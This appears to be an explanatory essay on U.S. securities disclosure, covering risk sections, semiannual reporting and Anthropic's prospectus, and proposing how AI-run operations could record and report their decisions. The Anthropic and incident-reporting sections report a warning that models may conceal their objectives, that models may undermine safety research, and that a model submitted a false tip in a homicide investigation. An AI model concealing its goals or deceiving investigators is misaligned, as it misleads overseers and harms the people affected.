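Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured this kind of specificity in a 2016 study by counting the names, places, dates and amounts in companies' risk sections. Share prices reacted more to reports with specific risk sections, and analysts assessed those companies' risks better. Some of the price reaction may have come from the events being reported, since a company with a serious new problem has more specifics to report.

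A vague warning does not always protect a company. Facebook warned investors that outsiders could misuse its users' data after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue because the warning presented past misuse as only a possibility.

Since 2020, the SEC has required companies whose risk section runs past 15 pages to add a summary of no more than two pages. In February 2026, Atkins and the head of the SEC's corporate filings division, James Moloney, complained that risk sections had become too long and defensive. JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* lists two remedies they suggested: a standard set of baseline risks and some relief from liability. A standard set would remove the most repetitive text, since companies would no longer each need to explain that recessions hurt sales. Relief from liability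 would address the motive for defensive writing, but it could also protect a company that did not disclose a risk it knew to be serious.

### Who reads the reports

*The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) examined records of requests to the SEC's public database from 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average public company's annual report only 28.4 times on the day it was filed and the day after, excluding automated requests. The median company had nine requests on the first day, according to a passage quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (2018). Loughran and McDonald concluded that investors generally do not do fundamental research on shares. But the records don't include anyone who read the report on the company's own website or through a service such as Bloomberg.

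The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in a 2011 article and a 2014 book that mandated disclosure usually fails, whether it concerns mortgages, medical treatment or phone contracts. People receive too many disclosures that are too long, and they ignore most of them. Lawmakers keep adding more because a disclosure rule costs the government little and offends few people.

The usual reply is that a few experts read on everyone's behalf. Suppose a fund manager learns from a footnote that a $20 share is worth only $18, and sells until the price falls to $18. The next buyer saves $2 without reading anything. Analysts and journalists also spread the news. The SEC's records partly fit this account, since most users visited the database only a few times a quarter while a small group used it almost daily. But many small companies have no analysts following them, and a report on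 something without a market price would need journalists, campaigners or officials to read it.

In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) tested how well experts read company reports. They compared American filings from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier ones. One of their measures of similarity divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either.

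Their main example is Baxter, a medical-products company. In its 2008 report, Baxter warned of possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pumps. A year later, it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The new sentence kept all 15 different words of the old one and added five, so the similarity is 15/20, or 75%. Baxter filed the new report on February 23, 2010, and its share price did not react. In late April and early May, the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps and then that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles.

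Baxter was not unusual. Over the year after filing, companies that had changed their text least outperformed those that had changed it most by 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month, after adjustment for common risk factors. For changes in the risk section alone, the difference reached 1.88 points a month. Prices hardly moved when the reports came out, but they did move later, when the news became public. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone, which Cohen and colleagues attribute partly to lawsuits over concealed bad news.

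The reports therefore still had some value despite the boilerplate. Repeated text may even have helped, because a change is easier to spot when the rest stays the same, but few investors seem to have looked. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* uses download records to study who did. The expert-reader argument is weaker for text than for figures. Cohen and colleagues point out that financial tables print last year's numbers beside this year's, while readers have to compare the text themselves. Making companies mark what they had changed would be a simple remedy. However, the sample ends in 2014, and traders now have better software and can read the paper, so the gap may have narrowed.

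### Plain English, tags and language models

In 1998 the SEC required companies to write the cover, summary and risk section of a prospectus in plain English, with short sentences, everyday words and the active voice. Dyer and colleagues found that annual reports became easier to read between 1998 and 2000, probably because of the rule, and then became harder to read in each of the next twelve years.

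Their measure was the *Fog index*, which estimates the years of education a reader needs:

0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with more than two syllables).

If sentences average 28 words and 25% of the words are long, the index is 0.4 × (28 + 25) = 21.2, which is also the median report's score and roughly a doctoral reading level. But the index counts "company" and "operations" as difficult words, so it exaggerates how hard the reports are for investors. Companies can also follow a plain-English rule without saying anything specific, for example by writing "Our business could suffer."

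Tagging makes figures easier to collect. Since 2009 the SEC has phased in a requirement that companies tag each number in their accounts with a standard computer-readable label, in a format called XBRL. A program can then collect the sales of 4,000 companies without anyone opening a report. Companies can invent their own labels when no standard one fits, which makes comparison harder. Elizabeth Blankespoor found that companies published more figures after tagging began, perhaps because they expected more people to use them.

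In an earlier study, Blankespoor and two colleagues found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened around the first tagged filings, possibly because large investors had the software to exploit the tags before small ones did. Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News* similarly says of filings in general that equal access to information does not give everyone an equal ability to use it.

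Language models may narrow that difference, since anyone can now ask one to read a filing. Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev had a 2023 version of ChatGPT, much weaker than today's models, summarize managers' commentaries and earnings calls. The summaries were often more than 70% shorter, and their tone explained share-price reactions better than the tone of the originals did. But a summary of Baxter's 2009 report could easily have dropped the word "substantial", so having the model compare the new report with the old one would be more useful.

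Companies also adapt to machine readers. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and many trading programs came to use it. Sean Cao and three colleagues found that companies whose reports were downloaded most often by machines later cut those words more than other companies did. They did not cut words that were negative only on an older, general-purpose list. Swapping words works less well against a language model, but a company can run its draft through the same models its readers use and revise it until the summary sounds reassuring. If companies had to mark their changes, some would probably make fewer.

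### From annual to quarterly reports

The SEC required only annual reports in 1934. Butler, Kraft and Weiss trace how that changed in *The effect of reporting frequency on the timeliness of earnings*. In 1945 the SEC feared that the end of war contracts would surprise investors, so it made companies with large military sales report quarterly. The next year it required most companies to report quarterly revenue, but not profit, after critics said that quarterly profits would mislead readers about seasonal businesses. It dropped the revenue rule in 1953, required half-yearly income reports in 1955, and introduced the quarterly Form 10-Q in 1970. Francis Wheat, who later led the group that designed the FASB, had headed the SEC study that recommended the form.

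Many companies were already reporting quarterly. The New York Stock Exchange had required it of newly listed companies since 1923, and by 1962 about 95% of its active domestic companies did it. Other exchanges resisted such a requirement because they feared companies would leave.

Butler and colleagues used those differences to compare companies that reported on different schedules between 1950 and 1973. They measured how early in the year a share price reflected that year's earnings. If good results eventually raise a share price by $10, a price that has risen $6 by midyear is timelier than one that has risen $4. They found little difference between companies that reported quarterly and those that reported half-yearly. Prices became timelier at companies that chose to switch to quarterly reports, but not at those the SEC forced to switch. Perhaps companies switched voluntarily when their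 investors needed the information, while investors in the other companies had already found it elsewhere.

Speed is only one possible benefit of frequent reporting. In 2012, Renhui Fu, Arthur Kraft and Huai Zhang used data from the same era and found that more frequent reporting was associated with a lower cost of raising capital. But in 2018, Kraft and two other colleagues found that companies invested less after they began reporting more often. A manager who expects investors to punish one weak quarter may postpone a new factory.

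Britain's experience suggests that returning to less frequent reporting would not reverse this. Britain required quarterly statements from 2007 to 2014. According to a study of British companies quoted by Americans for Financial Reform, which opposes the SEC's proposal, less frequent reporting is "not an effective remedy" for short-termism. Cohen Milstein's *SEC to Propose Rule Easing Financial Reporting Frequency from Quarterly to Semiannual* quotes the columnist James Mackintosh, who wrote that companies that switched to half-yearly reports did not change their investment or research spending. The British requirement was milder than the American one, though, because companies could fill their quarterly statements mostly with commentary instead of full accounts.

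### The proposal for Form 10-S

The SEC's proposal of May 5, 2026, would let companies choose each year between quarterly and semiannual reporting by ticking or not ticking a box on the annual report. Orrick's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Semiannual Reporting by Reporting Companies* (2026) explains that quarterly reporting would remain the default and that a company could not change its choice partway through the year. The new Form 10-S would have the same contents as a 10-Q but cover six months.

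For a large company whose financial year ends in December, the choice would affect when a fall in sales had to appear in a filed report.

| Sales start to fall in | Deadline with quarterly reports | Deadline with half-yearly reports |
|---|---|---|
| January | May 10 | August 9 |
| April | August 9 | August 9 |
| July | November 9 | March 1 |
| October | March 1 | March 1 |

Some events would still require a Form 8-K within days, but a gradual fall in sales usually would not. Many companies would also keep announcing quarterly earnings, which the proposal leaves optional. Those announcements do not need the auditor's review or executive certifications that a 10-Q requires. A company that continued them would save paperwork but still face pressure to meet quarterly targets, so it would gain little freedom to think long term.

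The savings are modest. The SEC estimates them at nearly $198,000 per company a year, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Atkins*. That amount matters to a tiny company but is unlikely to affect whether a billion-dollar company lists. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) rejects the idea that quarterly filings significantly reduce the number of public companies.

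Atkins argues that a company and its investors should decide how often it reports. In August he answered complaints about lost transparency by pointing out that the rule would make quarterly reports optional, not abolish them, according to Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026). The theory of voluntary disclosure gives him some support, since investors could lower their valuation of a company that switched to half-yearly reports for no good reason. A company couldn't stop quarterly reporting in the middle of a bad year, but its managers could choose the half-yearly schedule when they expected one.

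Lenders and underwriters would limit the choice. Many loan contracts require quarterly accounts. Underwriters want a *comfort letter*, in which the auditor gives some assurance that the company's finances have not deteriorated since its last accounts. ION Analytics reports that auditors generally cannot write one if those accounts are more than 134 days old. With half-yearly reports, the December accounts would be too old by mid-May and the June accounts by mid-November, so a company that often sells bonds would still need quarterly figures.

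Opponents of half-yearly reporting care most about what investors would lose. Knowledge at Wharton reports that four Wharton professors, Catherine Schrand, Christina Zhu, Paul Fischer and Richard Lambert, think the SEC has overstated the benefits and understated the harms. The D&O Diary's *Quarterly Reporting as Corporate Governance and Compliance Process Discipline* (2026) relays criticism that the SEC ignored evidence from countries that have already switched. Rice Business acknowledges that the 10-Q rarely breaks news about earnings, but the filing gives every company's figures in the same form and under the same legal discipline. If some companies reported half-yearly, an analyst comparing two retailers might have third-quarter accounts from only one.

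The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), a research group, reviewed the evidence and called the potential benefits unclear. The Shadow SEC, a group of law professors, would keep quarterly reports compulsory and considers the option only second best (*Shadow SEC Statement No. 8*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). SEC commissioner Hester Peirce suggested slimming down the 10-Q, instead of or as well as making it optional. An association of investment advisers also prefers a slimmer 10-Q, which seems the better compromise because it would reduce the work without delaying the news.

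*SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that about 97% of the 11,997 letters an Ohio State professor had individually classified by July 9 opposed the proposal, as did nearly 60,000 form letters. When the SEC asked about reporting frequency in 2018, only 43% of respondents opposed a change. The form letters partly reflect how well opponents organized, but a survey of 2,500 analysts and portfolio managers also found 62% against replacing quarterly filings. Only 32% expected companies to keep filing quarterly if they had the choice. Companies and their lawyers mostly support the proposal, though LexBlog's *Commenting on the Comment Letters* (2026) found that only one company, Eli Lilly, had announced it would switch.

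The comment period closed on July 6, and the SEC had not adopted the rule by late November. SEC rules often take 18 months to two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Unveils Plan to Let Companies Move to Semiannual Reports*, but Atkins has promised to move faster. The CFA Institute, which ran the survey, thinks half-yearly reporting could begin as soon as 2027.

### Cutting what companies report

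The SEC also wants companies to report less. In January 2026 it began a review of Regulation S-K, its rules for everything outside the financial statements. Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Announces Comprehensive Review of Regulation S-K* quotes SEC Chairman Atkins saying these rules had grown from the size of a gym locker to that of an AI data center. The agency later proposed withdrawing its climate disclosure rules (*Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). In September it proposed dropping the "glossy" annual report that companies send to shareholders (Beyoud, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*, 2026). Much of it repeats the 10-K, so investors would lose little.

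The SEC (2026) went further in its November 13 proposal on executive pay. Most companies would report individual pay for only two executives, the chief executive and the finance chief, instead of five or more. Companies would have to itemize an executive's perks only if they totaled more than $150,000, up from $10,000, but would still have to disclose material perks. Three new tables would replace the current four, and the written explanation would have to cover three topics instead of a list of 15 examples.

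Suppose the head of a company's largest division earns $20 million, more than the chief executive, and the chief executive's only perk is $140,000 of personal flights on the company jet. Shareholders can now learn both facts, but under the proposal they would generally learn neither, unless the company judged the flights material. The SEC's argument for the change is that such sums don't affect the value of a large company much. But shareholders also use pay figures to judge whether directors are controlling the managers, and having to report a payment can deter a company from making it, as Sommer observed of deals with insiders.

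Some of the current calculations are so complicated that simpler tables could help readers. But pay figures are specific and easy to compare across companies, and employee-related text was not among the topics that lengthened annual reports. The proposal would cut some of the most precise information companies publish and leave the boilerplate about risks for a later rule.

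## Using investor filings to see how AI companies operate

The SEC designed its disclosure forms for investors in ordinary businesses, but they also apply to AI developers that sell shares to the public. The best test so far of how much they reveal is the prospectus that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published on October 26, 2026. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, points out that most of what got attention had leaked weeks earlier. Unlike with a leak, however, investors can sue Anthropic and its directors if the prospectus is wrong.

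### What the accounts showed

The figures below are for the first half of 2026 and come from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026), and Kedrosky.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier |
| Revenue from customers who pay by usage | $13.1 billion |
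| Cost of serving customers | $2.4 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure for research | $9.7 billion |
| Operating loss | Over $0.7 billion |
| Interest income | $1.1 billion |
| Net loss | $80.75 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments on June 30 | $131 billion |

Anthropic's net loss is five times its revenue, but $72.4 billion of it is non-cash fair-value charges. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to notes that convert into shares. If a company borrows $100 on a note that the lender can exchange for ten shares, and the shares rise from $10 to $50, the note is worth $500 and the company reports a $400 loss without paying anyone. Mowshowitz therefore calls Anthropic profitable, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. Kedrosky calls it a bank with a money-losing AI business on the side, because its interest income exceeded its operating loss. Readers can judge between the two descriptions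 because the accounts contain both sets of figures.

The largest numbers are for computing that Anthropic has agreed to buy. Rijo noticed that the first public version left the total blank after "more than $". Kahn puts the commitments at no less than $475 billion for cloud computing and up to $750 billion including chip leases, and Mowshowitz says roughly $800 billion. At the third quarter's rate of revenue, the cloud purchases alone equal about seven years of sales. Anthropic owes much of this money even if it doesn't use the capacity, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. On June 30, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

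A company generally records no debt for services it has ordered but not yet received, so *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026) describes the infrastructure commitments as off the balance sheet. Someone who looked only at the balance sheet would miss the company's biggest financial risk.

The accounts were also 118 days old when they appeared, and even quarterly reporting is slow for a company growing this fast. Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, more than for the whole first half. Some people accused Anthropic of hiding that quarter, but he thinks 26 days was too little time to prepare full accounts to the standard of a prospectus.

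### Who controls the company

A prospectus has to explain what rights each kind of share carries, and in Anthropic's case those rights matter to more people than shareholders. According to the cover of its prospectus, a single share held by the seven founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. If the board had seven seats, the trust would fill at least four and the founders' share would decide the rest. Buyers of the public shares could not elect a director even if they all voted together.

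Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will run Anthropic for as long as they stay, because they can overrule the trust if the employees support them. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Outsiders asking who could halt a dangerous project can now at least base their arguments on the actual voting rules.

### How much of the work Claude does

In its prospectus, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Montoro (2026), who cites both figures in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that Anthropic does not specify what counts as a contribution.

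A rough calculation shows why the definition matters. If an engineer's daily output in 2024 counts as one unit, it is now 45 units. Assuming people wrote nearly all the code in 2024, a 90% share for Claude now would mean each engineer writes about 4.5 times as much unaided code as then, which is hard to believe. For people's own output just to have stayed the same, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. Either the true share is well above 90%, or the two figures measure different things. Neither figure shows how much of the code anyone checked.

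Anthropic is more specific about what could go wrong. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that misaligned behavior could undermine that work. Anthropic also warns that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at concealing their objectives. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) highlights further warnings that a flaw in one model could pass into its successors and compound, and that the company "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its own development until afterward.

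These warnings bear on a basic assumption of securities law, that managers know what their company is doing and only need a reason to tell others. If Claude does most of the work and few people check it, Anthropic's managers could honestly sign a report that is wrong.

### Harms that count only as costs

The risk section of Anthropic's SEC filing runs to 69,800 words. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them. Admitting this is better than warning that people *might* get around them. Facebook was sued over that kind of wording.

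Chakravorti objects that harms such as catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents appear only as financial risks to Anthropic. Anthropic also lists its public statements about AI's dangers as a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation."

This follows from the materiality test, which is based only on what matters to investors. In July 2026, according to Philadelphia police, one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation. That matters to the detectives and the victim's family, but it is unlikely to affect the value of a company that Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put at $1.5 trillion. Even a $100 million loss would be less than 0.01% of that value. A harm that other people bear and Anthropic never pays for doesn't count under this test unless it drives away customers or brings in regulators.

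Chakravorti compared the prospectus with a 103-entry register of AI harms that he assembled with the charity Oxfam. The cases he found missing included a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm, a Polish doctor whose skills had weakened from relying on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker traumatized by labeling toxic content. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and does not mention the loss of human skills.

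He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the burdens its products could place on everyone else. Anthropic would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Outsiders would want to know much the same about any AI-run operation. Investors should care too, because the cost of checking reduces a customer's savings from using AI.

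His examples are less convincing as evidence of gaps in this prospectus. The Dutch scandal began years before Anthropic existed, and the report he links about the Kenyan workers concerns OpenAI. Anthropic could reasonably answer that it should not have to account for an entire industry. A Public Risk Statement would need a rule for deciding which harms to attribute to each company. Ordinary accounts don't have this problem because a company knows which bills it has paid.

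As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already balance shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct materially affects, and report at least every two years on how it has served those people. Chakravorti says its reports so far describe effort and not results. The duty is also weak, because Delaware law requires the report to go only to shareholders, and only shareholders with a large enough stake, not the people affected, can sue over the balancing.

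Mowshowitz, who read the text for tone as well as content, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He complains that existential risk appears briefly and in the passive voice. The main sentence does begin "Concerns have been raised", although Anthropic adds that some of those concerns came from inside the company. Nolan, by contrast, calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Both reactions are fair. Few companies warn investors about human extinction, but Anthropic's chief executive has publicly estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, and a worried reader might expect more than a cautious sentence.

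Mowshowitz also found a business plan among the repetition. He says Anthropic's central aim is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. This is useful to the public, but Anthropic disclosed it because it matters to investors. The interests of investors and the public overlap most on the plans that a company's future depends on.

### Which developers file

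SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the SEC the same month. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had not decided when to list. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and publish accounts under its rules.

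Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have filed reports for years, but their AI work is part of much larger businesses. Alphabet, for example, reports the cost of developing its general AI models together with other shared corporate costs. Anthropic's prospectus is unusually informative partly because the company does little besides AI. A private hospital chain or a government office files nothing with the SEC, even if it hands most of its decisions to AI.

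### Liability for claims about AI

Anthropic's prospectus carries more weight than a blog post because investors can sue over it under section 11. But they would have to prove a statement wrong, which is difficult for the 90% figure when nobody outside knows what Anthropic counts as a contribution.

The SEC has had most success with claims that were easier to check. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI, a practice lawyers call "AI washing". Delphia had falsely claimed to feed clients' spending and social-media data into a system that chose investments. In January 2025 the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, a listed company whose product took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the product eliminated human order-taking, although most orders needed human help.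 That April the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers abroad had completed the purchases by hand.

All these companies allegedly claimed more automation than they had. A company could also have reason to understate its automation, for instance by telling patients that doctors reviewed every diagnosis when they reviewed one in fifty. The same fraud rules would cover that falsehood only if it misled investors about something that mattered to them.

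Private suits have also become more common. Cornerstone Research counted 7 AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. In one, investors accuse Apple of overstating how soon it could add AI features to its assistant, Siri. These suits are about investors' losses on shares, so they do little to expose an AI system that works badly for the public while sales hold up.

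In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which gives the agency advice it need not follow, recommended three disclosures:

- what the company means by "artificial intelligence"
- how its board oversees the use of AI, if it does
- where material, how the company uses AI and with what effect, separately for its internal operations and for its dealings with consumers

Requiring a definition would help with the problem in Anthropic's figure, but each company could still choose its own, so readers might not be able to compare figures across companies. The committee's list would also cover ordinary companies that use AI, which tend to be overlooked because attention goes to developers. Atkins, the SEC's chairman, was unenthusiastic, arguing that existing rules already require companies to disclose AI's material effects and that the agency should not write special rules for each new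 development.

### Earlier attempts to serve the public through investor filings

Congress has used securities filings for purposes other than informing investors. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it directed the SEC to make companies report whether tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors, where armed groups were getting money from the mines. Legislators hoped publicity would cut off that money. Under the SEC's 2012 rule, a company had to ask its suppliers where the metal came from and, if it might be from the region, investigate and file a report. The SEC estimated the initial cost of compliance at $3 billion to $4 billion.

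Minerals are hard to trace because a phone maker may be several steps removed from a mine, and smelters mix ores from many mines. In the first year of reporting under the SEC's conflict minerals rule, about two-thirds of companies could not determine where their minerals came from. Reporting improved later, but in 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It also found that the rule was associated with the spread of violence around small gold mines, possibly because gold is easy to smuggle. In 2017 the SEC's staff said it would not recommend action against companies that skipped the supply-chain investigation the rule required.

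The same Act had a more encouraging result for mine safety. It made companies that own mines include their safety citations and deaths in their SEC filings, although the mine regulator already published these records on its website. Hans Christensen and three colleagues found that, relative to mines whose owners did not file with the SEC, citations at these mines fell by 11%, injuries by 13%, and productivity by about 1%. Including already public records in investor filings seems to have changed how managers ran the mines.

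A mine owner knows about an accident at its own mine, can prevent the next one, and cannot easily falsify a record that an inspector holds. A phone maker, however, had to discover facts about strangers to meet its disclosure duty. An AI developer would be more like the mine owner if it reported unauthorized actions by its own systems, and more like the phone maker if it reported on the social effects of its customers' products.

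The SEC's climate rule never took effect. Congress had not ordered climate reports, so the agency had to justify them as information for investors. Its 2022 proposal would have made some companies report emissions by their suppliers and customers. The final rule of March 2024 dropped that requirement and made larger companies report their own emissions only if those emissions were material. States and businesses sued, and the SEC suspended the rule within a month. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC stopped defending the rule in court, and in 2026 it proposed withdrawing it. A disclosure duty that rests on an agency's general powers can disappear after an election, whereas the conflict-minerals duty has survived, in weakened form, because Congress wrote it into law.

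### Constitutional limits on compelled statements

The First Amendment limits what the government can make people say as well as what it can stop them from saying. The leading case on business disclosures is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline him for the omission. It held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Governments usually meet that test. If it does not apply, they must meet a harder one, which requires at least that the rule directly serve a substantial interest without compelling more speech than necessary.

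Part of the conflict-minerals rule failed the harder test in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. The rule required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A federal appeals court struck down that requirement in 2014 and reaffirmed its decision in 2015 by two votes to one. The majority held that *Zauderer* applied only to advertising and similar statements at the point of sale. It also considered the label controversial because the label made a company take moral responsibility for a war. The dissenting judge considered the phrase factual because the law defined it. The rest of the reporting duty, which the manufacturers had not challenged on First Amendment grounds, stayed in force.

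The wording of any AI reporting requirement therefore matters. Requiring a company to call its system "not adequately supervised" makes it condemn itself in the government's words, and is much easier to challenge than requiring it to publish a fact, such as that people reviewed 12% of the system's decisions. Even a requirement to report facts may be open to challenge if the company has to take a position to collect them. In 2024 another federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social-media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because the reports would require opinions on disputed subjects.

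Ordinary financial reporting has largely escaped such challenges, but courts have not clearly defined what counts as ordinary financial reporting. California has one law requiring large companies to report their greenhouse-gas emissions and another requiring them to report their climate-related financial risks. In November 2025 the same appeals court suspended the financial-risk law while it heard a First Amendment challenge, but left the emissions law in place.

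Companies and the federal government are now raising these arguments against AI laws. In December 2025 xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. By then President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose information.

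## Deciding what an AI-run operation must record and report

When Congress required companies to publish accounts, most of them already kept books. They disagreed about how to value a factory, but they all counted dollars and recorded a sale in much the same way. A company that hands its decisions to AI has no comparable records, so a law that only required it to report on those decisions would let it choose what to count.

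### What bookkeepers could take for granted

Accounting uses money as a common unit, so a company can add rent, wages and steel together, and an outsider can compare the total with another company's. Decisions have no common unit like this. If an insurer's AI system correctly approves 1,000 claims for broken phones and wrongly refuses one for a burned house, it is right 99.9% of the time, but that rate gives the house claim no more weight than a phone claim.

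Accountants also use *double entry*, recording each transaction in two places so that a company's assets always equal its debts plus what belongs to its owners. If a clerk enters a sale as $2 million of revenue but only $200,000 owed by the customer, the books don't balance and someone looks for the error. Double entry catches mistakes better than fraud. WorldCom's false entries balanced because its staff added to assets every dollar they took out of costs.

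Fraud is harder when somebody else holds a matching record, which is why auditors check a company's records with its customers and banks. But if an AI system decides not to look further into a claim, there may be no record of that choice outside the company.

### What could stand in for them

In some operations, things other than money must balance too. An insurer that starts a quarter with 6,000 undecided claims and receives 50,000 more has to account for 56,000. Each one is decided, withdrawn or still open, and if the numbers don't add up, claims have gone missing.

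Two separate records could provide some of the checks of double-entry bookkeeping. An action log would show what the system did and when, which version of the model it used, and which documents it worked from. An authorization record would show which person or standing rule allowed each action. Every payment in the log should match an authorization. If different staff keep the two records on different systems, anyone hiding an unauthorized payment would have to alter both.

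Outsiders also hold a few matching records. Claimants have their letters, banks have the payments, and the model's supplier has its bills. Computing use is especially promising because it comes in standard units and someone usually charges for it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's description of computing as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But it measures only how much work a system does, and refusing a valid claim can take as little computing as paying it.

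Override rates and incident counts, two other popular measures, are easy to misread. If people overrule an AI system in 1% of cases, the system may be very good or the people may not be paying attention. A company that reports 40 incidents may be more dangerous than one that reports five, or it may just search for incidents more thoroughly.

### What the law requires of developers

Three laws require reports from the developers of the most powerful AI models. Two set the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations in training, and the European Union's sets it at 10²⁵. Running 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a developer would take about 290 days to reach the higher threshold and about 29 days to reach the lower.

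| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Much the same developers | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties generally above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Main contents | A published safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Technical documents and a summary of training data; above the threshold, also risk assessments |
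| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

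At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, California's maximum penalty equals about eight minutes of sales.

The European code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Most of the large developers signed it, though Meta refused. Signatories have two days to report an incident involving a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and the measures taken against them.

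California's law comes closest to quarterly reporting. A large developer must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The public doesn't see these summaries or the incident reports, but the office must publish an anonymized overview each year starting in 2027.

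The California law defines reportable incidents narrowly. They include deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer. The false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police would probably not have been reportable.

There is no equivalent federal law. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

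### What it requires of everyone else

An insurer that buys a model from one of these developers and lets it decide claims has no duty to report under the two state laws. The developer does have to report, and it knows how it trained the model, but it doesn't know whose claims the insurer refused. The insurer knows that but has little idea how the model was trained, so a duty that falls on only one of them leaves out either the training or the claims decisions.

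The European law puts duties on "deployers", organizations that use an AI system in their work, when the use is on its list of high-risk uses. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, have competent people oversee it and report serious incidents. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The list includes setting prices and assessing risks for life and health insurance but does not mention deciding claims. If a deployer keeps logs only for the six-month minimum, they could already be deleted when someone sues over a refusal a year later.

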